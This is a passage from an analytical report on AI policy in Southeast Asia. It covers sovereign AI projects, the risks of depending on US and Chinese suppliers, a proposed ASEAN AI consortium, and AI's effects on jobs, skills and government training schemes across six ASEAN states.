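The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Malaysia signed with the US in October 2025, puts direct pressure on Malaysia's government. Fong wrote in February 2026 that it discourages preferential economic cooperation with "a country that jeopardises essential US interests". If Malaysia pursued such cooperation, US tariffs on its goods would return to 24%. A state project with a Chinese supplier might count as preferential cooperation, though a private operator's lease to a Chinese tenant would not obviously do so. The uncertainty alone could make officials cautious.

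It is too early to measure the effect of the November rule. A property consultant told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" and that projects heavily reliant on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. The former project manager said that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. The Star's *AI economy* (2026), however, called Malaysian data centre investment "phenomenal" even after the rule. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all approved investment, but those approvals came before the rule, so they don't show how investors will respond to it. Sites that run social media or e-commerce services for established clients should be less exposed than those planned around Chinese AI companies.

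### Sovereign AI, layer by layer

Sovereign AI is a state's attempt to control some or all of the AI stack, the layers from chips and data centres to models and applications. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced Malaysia's first large attempt, a national AI system that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips and use a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The announcement caused controversy almost at once, and the government backtracked, describing itself as "fiercely independent" in its choice of technology.

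In *Unpacking Sovereign AI*, written for the Tech for Good Institute in August 2025, Loo accepts that Malaysia will depend on foreign chips but sees room for it to lead in local data, infrastructure and talent. Her case is strongest on data. Malaysia amended its data protection act in 2024 and passed a law that lets federal agencies share data. She proposes that it develop rules for sharing data for particular uses of AI, and that other ASEAN states could copy these rules. Malaysia can do all this without approval from the United States or China. Talent takes longer to develop, and Malaysia has been losing skilled workers for years.

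Infrastructure is the weakest of the three. Loo counts data centres in Malaysia as local infrastructure, but Chai's study shows why a data centre's location is a poor guide to who controls it. In *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, Chang (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found a similar limit in the sovereign AI packages sold by Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, which give buyers control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology. That control is still useful to a ministry that wants to keep health records under Malaysian law, but it would not help the ministry replace its chips.

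AI projects in Vietnam, Singapore and Indonesia combine local and foreign technology in different ways. In Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption* (2026), Tobias Burgers and Tran Thao Nguyen describe how FPT, a state-linked Vietnamese technology company, runs its main computing centre on Nvidia chips and offers models through its own cloud service. Vietnam therefore controls the service but not the supply of hardware.

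Singapore's SEA-LION is a family of language models for the region. The minister of state Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that it is part of a S$70 million national programme. Accounts differ on how the team builds the models. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* describes the team taking an existing open model, such as those Alibaba and Meta release, training it further on data in 13 regional languages and then fine-tuning it. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) describes training from scratch on a Google architecture. The two probably refer to different versions. In both accounts, the region contributes mostly data and training, and the starting design is foreign.

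Indonesia's Sahabat-AI adds another step. Its developers used SEA-LION as a base and adapted it for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

| Project | Local or regional layers | Foreign layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPT, Vietnam | Cloud service; help in developing a specialised model, Semikong | Nvidia chips | Burgers and Tran |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | Public funding; regional language data; further training | Open base model or model architecture | Fulcrum; Taipei Times; Tan |
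| Sahabat-AI, Indonesia | Adaptation to Indonesian languages, on top of SEA-LION | The foreign technology under SEA-LION | Fulcrum; Taipei Times |

A model built for Southeast Asian languages may still come from a foreign supplier. Alibaba's research arm released one covering much the same languages as SEA-LION within days of SEA-LION's debut in December 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025).

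### Does mixing suppliers reduce dependence?

Many governments in the region respond to the rivalry between the United States and China by hedging, or keeping ties with both to avoid depending on either. Burgers and Tran argue that this has only partly succeeded in AI, because it usually produces a foreign model or platform that the country has adapted but does not control. However, they don't say what would count as success, and an adapted system may be enough for a hospital or tax office.

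In her Straits Times commentary *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan writes that dependence becomes a vulnerability when a user cannot replace a supplier quickly, affordably and without serious disruption. In a second commentary, for Fulcrum, she argues that SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI show the region can combine American, Chinese and local technology, but that doing so does not automatically reduce dependence.

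A simple calculation supports her argument. Suppose an American and a Chinese supplier each have a 10% chance of cutting off access in a given year, independently of each other. If either could provide the same layer and the user can switch, access fails only when both cut it off, a 1% chance. If the system needs both American chips and a Chinese model, it fails when either supplier cuts off access, a 19% chance. That is almost twice the risk of buying the whole system from one supplier, even though using two looks more balanced.

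Open models are the easier layer to secure by Chan's test. An agency that has downloaded one can keep using it after the developer or its government changes policy, though it may miss later improvements. Closed models are riskier. Mako notes that the US imposed controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. Chips are the hardest layer to replace. FPT would have to find another supplier with enough chips and then adapt its software to them. Malaysia's experience suggests that turning to Huawei, the obvious alternative to Nvidia, creates political problems.

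Chan also warns that switching gets harder over time, as an AI system becomes part of an organisation's data and routines. A government that wants a workable second option therefore has to pay for it early, by testing another model on the same task or keeping its data in a form that another provider can use. This costs money every year and may never be needed, so it is hard to defend in a budget.

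### An Airbus for ASEAN

Burgers and Tran want governments to hedge together. They borrow a proposal from Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan for a public–private consortium modelled on Airbus, in which middle powers' national AI laboratories would build products and sell them as a public utility does. Burgers and Tran would apply the idea to ASEAN and extend it to regional cloud capacity, chips and possibly competitive foundation models.

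They also cite the Cold War as a precedent, arguing that Southeast Asian states won autonomy then by hedging collectively. The precedent is doubtful because Thailand and the Philippines were treaty allies of the United States, and Vietnam sided with the Soviet Union.

Airbus shows that a joint project can succeed without making every part. It began in 1970 as a consortium backed by the French and West German governments, and its first airliner flew with American engines. But Airbus had a few rich founders with aircraft industries to combine, while ASEAN has eleven members with very different means. Singapore's S$70 million model programme is far smaller than the S$38.9 billion of data centre and cloud projects that Malaysia approved in nine months, though most of the money for those projects is not public money that Malaysia could redirect. Fortune argues that for Cambodia and Laos, hedging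 matters far less than building basic capacity.

ASEAN members also have different interests in a joint AI model. Malaysia earns money by hosting American and Chinese companies and may not want to sponsor a competitor to them. Vietnam classes digital systems as strategic assets and requires some data to stay in the country, but a joint model would need members to pool data. In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit*, Singapore's digital minister named data policies and sovereignty as possible pitfalls for the region. Aqil (2026) reported in *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* that members also face competing invitations from the American-led Pax Silica initiative and China's WAICO.

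To attract paying customers, a regional consortium would have to be clearly better at Khmer or Javanese, or more trustworthy with public data. Unlike airlines, which had to buy their aircraft, a ministry can download a capable Chinese model for free. According to Fong's figures, Chinese models grew from 13% to about 30% of global use during 2025.

A smaller group of governments could avoid some of these problems. The Lowy Institute's *Pathfinding lets Singapore lead on economic security without dividing ASEAN*, published on 3 December 2026, argues that deeper economic integration may depend less on consensus than on willing members moving first. Singapore and Indonesia already share work through SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI, and three or four governments could together fund language data, tests and model training for much less than a chip industry would cost. They would still have to buy chips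 abroad, on terms that Washington or Beijing could change.

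## Skills, jobs and uneven use of AI

Fong found that building skills was one of the three aims the national strategies shared. Chips and models do little for a country whose companies don't know how to use them. But this aim covers several problems. A country may lack specialists who build AI, workers and firms able to use it, or help for people whose jobs it changes. A policy that addresses one of these problems may leave the others unsolved. For example, training more engineers won't help a redundant call centre agent find another job.

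ISEAS writers treat skills as a limit on what any AI strategy can achieve. Jayant Menon, a visiting senior fellow, said in *Asean is already economically divided. AI will make it worse* (The Straits Times) that low skill levels and the limited quality of schools and universities would hold back the region's poorer countries. In *Digital Transformation in Indonesia's Labour Market*, an ISEAS Perspective paper, Wihardja, Pradana and colleagues (2024) argued that Indonesia should pair opening its digital sector to investors with better education, labour policies that can adapt to changing work, and better internet access.

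Having AI specialists does not guarantee that a country's firms will use AI widely. Singapore has about 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, seven times Malaysia's rate. But in a 2026 survey by its manpower ministry, cited in the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), 71.5% of firms had not begun to adopt AI and only 3.8% had built it into their core business. The adoption rate was 76.4% among firms with more than 500 employees and 23.9% among those with fewer than 25.

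The ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, also estimated that about 80 million workers in ASEAN, 22.9% of the total, have more than minimal exposure to generative AI, meaning that it could technically do or assist with some of their tasks. Only 3.3% of workers are in the most exposed occupations. Singapore has the highest overall share, at 42.2%, followed by the Philippines at 28.1%. These numbers depend heavily on the method. The consultancy Access Partnership counted jobs that AI could "reshape or disrupt" and put the regional total at 164 million, about twice the ILO's.

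### Lin's argument about widening gaps

Joanne Lin, a senior fellow at ISEAS, told the Straits Times in 2025 that in the near term AI was "more likely to widen gaps in South-east Asia", because countries start from different levels of reliable power, affordable internet, cloud access, digital skills and data governance. She expected the more advanced economies to become more productive sooner. Gains elsewhere would come slowly, because adoption is harder outside big cities and without large companies to support it. She also warned that supply chains could concentrate in a few digital hubs.

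The article presents her argument alongside talent estimates from the consultancy BCG, investment totals from the OECD, and seller survey results from the shopping platform Lazada and the research firm Kantar.

| State | AI professionals per 1,000 workers | AI venture capital | Online sellers using AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.5 | US$8.4 billion | 39% |
| Indonesia | About 0.2 | Just under US$2 billion | 42% |
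| Vietnam | About 0.2 | A fraction of Indonesia's | 42% |
| Thailand | About 0.2 | A fraction of Indonesia's | 39% |
| Philippines | About 0.2 | Not given | 32% |
| Malaysia | 0.5 | A fraction of Indonesia's | 26% |

Singapore has three quarters of ASEAN's AI venture capital, but Indonesia and Vietnam lead in AI use among sellers. The most likely reason is that the two figures measure different activities. Venture capital mostly funds companies that develop products. A trader in Surabaya can write product descriptions or answer customers, often cheaply, with an AI tool that somebody else financed and built. Some of the money recorded in Singapore may also go to startups whose customers are in Indonesia.

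The seller survey is a weak test of Lin's argument because it covers people who already sell online and leaves out the villages and small workshops she had in mind. Sellers who use AI to write listings also don't necessarily sell more. Malaysia fits her argument least, since it has better infrastructure and more specialists than Indonesia but the lowest use of the six countries.

Figures on the general public fit her argument better. Microsoft data in the ILO brief show that the share of people using generative AI rose by 2.3 percentage points in Singapore between the first and second halves of 2025, but by only 0.5 points in Cambodia and 0.7 in Myanmar. The poorest members were falling behind, at least over that period, but Vietnam's share rose as fast as Singapore's.

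Lin thought each government would have to provide its own broadband and digital literacy programmes. ASEAN could close part of the gap through the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a regional digital trade deal that members were still negotiating when she spoke.

### The 300,000 outsourcing jobs

Outsourcing companies in the Philippines employ close to two million people to answer calls and do office work for foreign clients. In his 2025 Fulcrum commentary, Enriquez wrote that AI could remove up to 300,000 of these jobs, or roughly 15%. He attributed the number only to "current estimates".

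The figure of 300,000 job losses goes back at least to August 2024, when Bloomberg reported a forecast by Avasant, a firm that advises the outsourcing industry. The News International's *The world's call centre capital is gripped by AI fear* (2024) carried the story. Avasant forecast that, over five years, AI could eliminate up to 300,000 jobs and create up to 100,000. Enriquez mentioned neither the five years nor the new jobs. His 15% also implies a workforce of two million, while Bloomberg put it at 1.7 million, of which 300,000 is nearly 18%.

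The Bloomberg story did not explain Avasant's method. Others have since repeated the estimate, which makes it look better supported than it is. *Philippine IT-BPM industry firm in facing AI challenges* (Basijan, 2024) attributed it to Bloomberg. The labour secretary then repeated both of Avasant's numbers, according to the Inquirer's *How AI is changing call centers in the Philippines*. All of these accounts probably rely on one consultancy's forecast.

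A rough calculation suggests the forecast is at least plausible. In a 2023 study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised output per hour by 14% on average. If two million workers became 14% more productive and clients bought no extra work, companies would need about 245,000 fewer people.

Industry figures reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* show that call centre employment in the Philippines still rose every year from 2016 to 2025, to two million. The economist Torsten Slok attributed this to the falling cost of each call, which leads companies to serve more customers through more channels. The trade site Outsource Accelerator reported that a contact centre association counted 60,000 additional workers in 2025 and projected another 50,000 for 2026.

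This growth doesn't refute Avasant's forecast, which runs to 2029. A sector can lose 300,000 jobs to AI and still expand if it adds more elsewhere. Avasant also made the forecast when most outsourcing companies used AI to assist human agents, and software that handles whole tasks by itself has become more common since then. But quoting the 300,000 as a coming fall in total employment goes beyond the forecast, and total employment has so far risen.

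The change may affect young workers sooner. The ILO found that youth employment in highly exposed clerical occupations fell sharply in the Philippines between 2022 and 2024. It does not attribute the fall to AI, and youth unemployment did not rise in 2023. Still, if companies keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, the drop in hiring will not be visible in the industry's total headcount for a while.

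Enriquez also feared that Filipinos would be left with the mechanical parts of training AI systems. Avasant's 100,000 new jobs are in roles such as training algorithms and curating data, so they may include that kind of work. AI is also changing existing jobs. Mylene Cabalona, a Manila call centre worker who heads a labour group, told the Straits Times that AI tools now monitor agents' tone and mark them down for not sounding cheerful, even when the customer is shouting.

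### Office and sales jobs in the other states

Maria Monica Wihardja, the ISEAS economist who led the 2024 paper on Indonesia, sees a similar threat to mid-skilled jobs. She told the Straits Times that sales and customer service work in Indonesia and Vietnam was "already being hollowed out". She expects these workers to move down into farming or front-line services unless they get better training. Indonesia has a lot to lose because services provided about 37 million of its 52 million net new jobs between 2005 and 2025, according to the Lowy Institute's *Indonesia's wrong AI race risks leaving women behind*.

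The ILO's evidence on Vietnam is more encouraging, as employment in the most exposed occupations kept growing, including among young people. Both accounts may be right, because the ILO's most exposed group includes many clerical jobs, while Wihardja was discussing sales and customer service. Her 2024 paper also covers digital change in general, and online shopping can eliminate sales jobs without AI.

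ISEAS appears to have published little on AI and employment in Singapore or Thailand, despite its Thai country programme. Other institutions have published more. Thailand's state planning agency counts 8.7 million workers exposed to generative AI and expects fewer openings for new graduates, according to The Nation's *NESDC says 8.7m Thai workers are exposed to GenAI's impact on jobs*. The ILO found the same fall in youth employment in exposed jobs in Thailand as in the Philippines. RSIS's *Mismatched Multidimensional Labour Market Frictions and National Innovation Systems* adds that many older Thai workers have weak digital skills, while young people are concentrated in fields outside science and technology.

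Cheng, Chong and colleagues (2025) rated 4.2 million workers in Malaysia, or 28% of the labour force, as highly exposed. They used their own measure, so the figure is not comparable with the ILO's. They were writing for ISIS Malaysia, a Kuala Lumpur institute separate from ISEAS.

### Robots and factory work

The ILO's estimates leave out industrial robots, which account for a good part of the risk to factory workers. John Lee discusses robots in an October 2025 ISEAS Perspective paper, adapted for Fulcrum as *The AI-Robotics Revolution, China-US Rivalry and Southeast Asia*. He argues that China is best placed to combine AI with robots on a large scale, because it has a huge manufacturing sector, an ageing population and suppliers for nearly every component. By 2023 it accounted for half of the world's industrial robot installations.

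Chinese manufacturers are bringing this equipment to Southeast Asia as they build factories there. China's exports of factory robots grew by almost 60% in the first half of 2025, and the three largest destinations were Vietnam, Mexico and Thailand. Prices are also falling. The Chinese company Unitree launched a humanoid robot at $16,000 in 2024 and by late 2025 was selling another for $5,900.

Lee says little about how this will affect the region's factory workers and does not estimate job losses. That is a serious omission for countries that attract factories partly with low wages. Jochen Wirtz, a professor at the National University of Singapore, warned in the Straits Times that automation could erode the Philippines' labour-cost advantage in outsourcing. Cheap robots could also erode Vietnam's labour-cost advantage in assembly work, and the ILO's exposure figures would not show it.

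Most Southeast Asian firms use little advanced technology and cannot afford the heavy spending needed to catch up. Chinese suppliers have learned to sell low-cost AI tools to small firms and adapt them to each customer, and Lee thinks this model would suit the region.

He sees possible niches for the region in working with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are building their own robot supply chains. Malaysia has a ten-year licensing deal with the British chip designer Arm, and a Malaysian company has unveiled an AI processor for factories, farms and city services. These examples point towards adapting AI to particular machines and industries rather than building general models.

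Robotics needs specialists, and Lee notes that China has begun to attract the few in Southeast Asia. Washington could also make export licences for American AI conditional on avoiding Chinese robot parts.

### What governments are paying for

The six governments have chosen rather different measures.

Indonesia wants 100,000 "AI talents" a year, the journalist Mochamad Azhar reported from a government speech in September 2025 in *Indonesia's AI conundrum*. If these are specialists, the target is hardly credible. BCG's rate of 0.2 per 1,000 implies about 30,000 AI professionals in a workforce of around 150 million, so Indonesia would have to train more than three times that number every year. Officials are probably counting people with much less training. In *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #3*, a record of a 2025 meeting in Jakarta, Koh distinguishes between everyday users, developers and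 the regulators who oversee both. Indonesia's target would be easier to judge if it were broken down in the same way. Koh also cites a projected shortage of 2.5 million digital professionals by 2030.

Vietnam plans to train 50,000 people for the chip and AI industries by 2030, including 5,000 AI specialists, according to DTiNews.

Malaysia set aside RM1.36 billion for AI in its 2026 budget. The Star's *'It's like a great kitchen with not enough chefs'* gives no figure for how much of that is for training, but reports that many firms see a lack of skills, particularly among mid-career staff, as a barrier to adopting AI. University courses for new engineers would do little for those staff.

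Thailand is spending 1,621 million baht, or about 324 baht (US$9) per person, to offer five million people a year's use of professional AI tools through its TH-AI Passport. The scheme was controversial before anyone had used it, and critics referred it to anti-corruption agencies, as The Star's *Thailand's 1.6-bil-baht AI gamble* (2026) and The Nation reported. The Standard's *The AI Pass* (2026) asked whether the state was building lasting skills or only buying subscriptions.

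The rules partly address this. After at least 30 days of free use, people must complete AI courses to earn more credits, a deputy minister told Thairath. More than a million people had registered by 20 August 2026. The number who finish the courses will matter more, and the government should publish it before spending the further 900 million baht proposed for a second phase. Anyone aged 15 or over can join, so the scheme does not target the workers or small firms that most need help.

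According to The Business Times' *Beyond the Ikea moment* (2026), Singapore plans to train 100,000 workers to combine AI with their professional knowledge, starting with accountants and lawyers, and offers six months of free premium tools. Its "Champions of AI" programme, described on the government site MyCareersFuture, is for a select group of companies, although the manpower survey suggests that small firms need the help more.

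The Philippines has promised to retrain more than 300,000 outsourcing workers, People Matters reported, which happens to match Avasant's upper limit for job losses.

| State | Measure | Shortage it mainly addresses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 100,000 AI-trained people a year | Specialists or users, depending on the definition | Azhar |
| Vietnam | 5,000 AI specialists by 2030 | Specialists | DTiNews |
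| Malaysia | RM1.36 billion for AI in 2026 | Unclear | The Star |
| Thailand | AI tools and courses for five million people | Users | Thairath |
| Singapore | AI training for 100,000 workers | Users, and people whose jobs AI changes | The Business Times |
| Philippines | Retraining for over 300,000 outsourcing workers | People whose jobs AI changes | People Matters |

RSIS (2026) observes that Southeast Asian policy on AI and labour focuses more on upskilling than on protecting jobs or workers. Apart from Malaysia's allocation, every measure in the table provides training or tools, and none replaces the wages of people who lose their jobs while they look for another. The ILO lists social protection among the investments the region needs, alongside skills and digital infrastructure.
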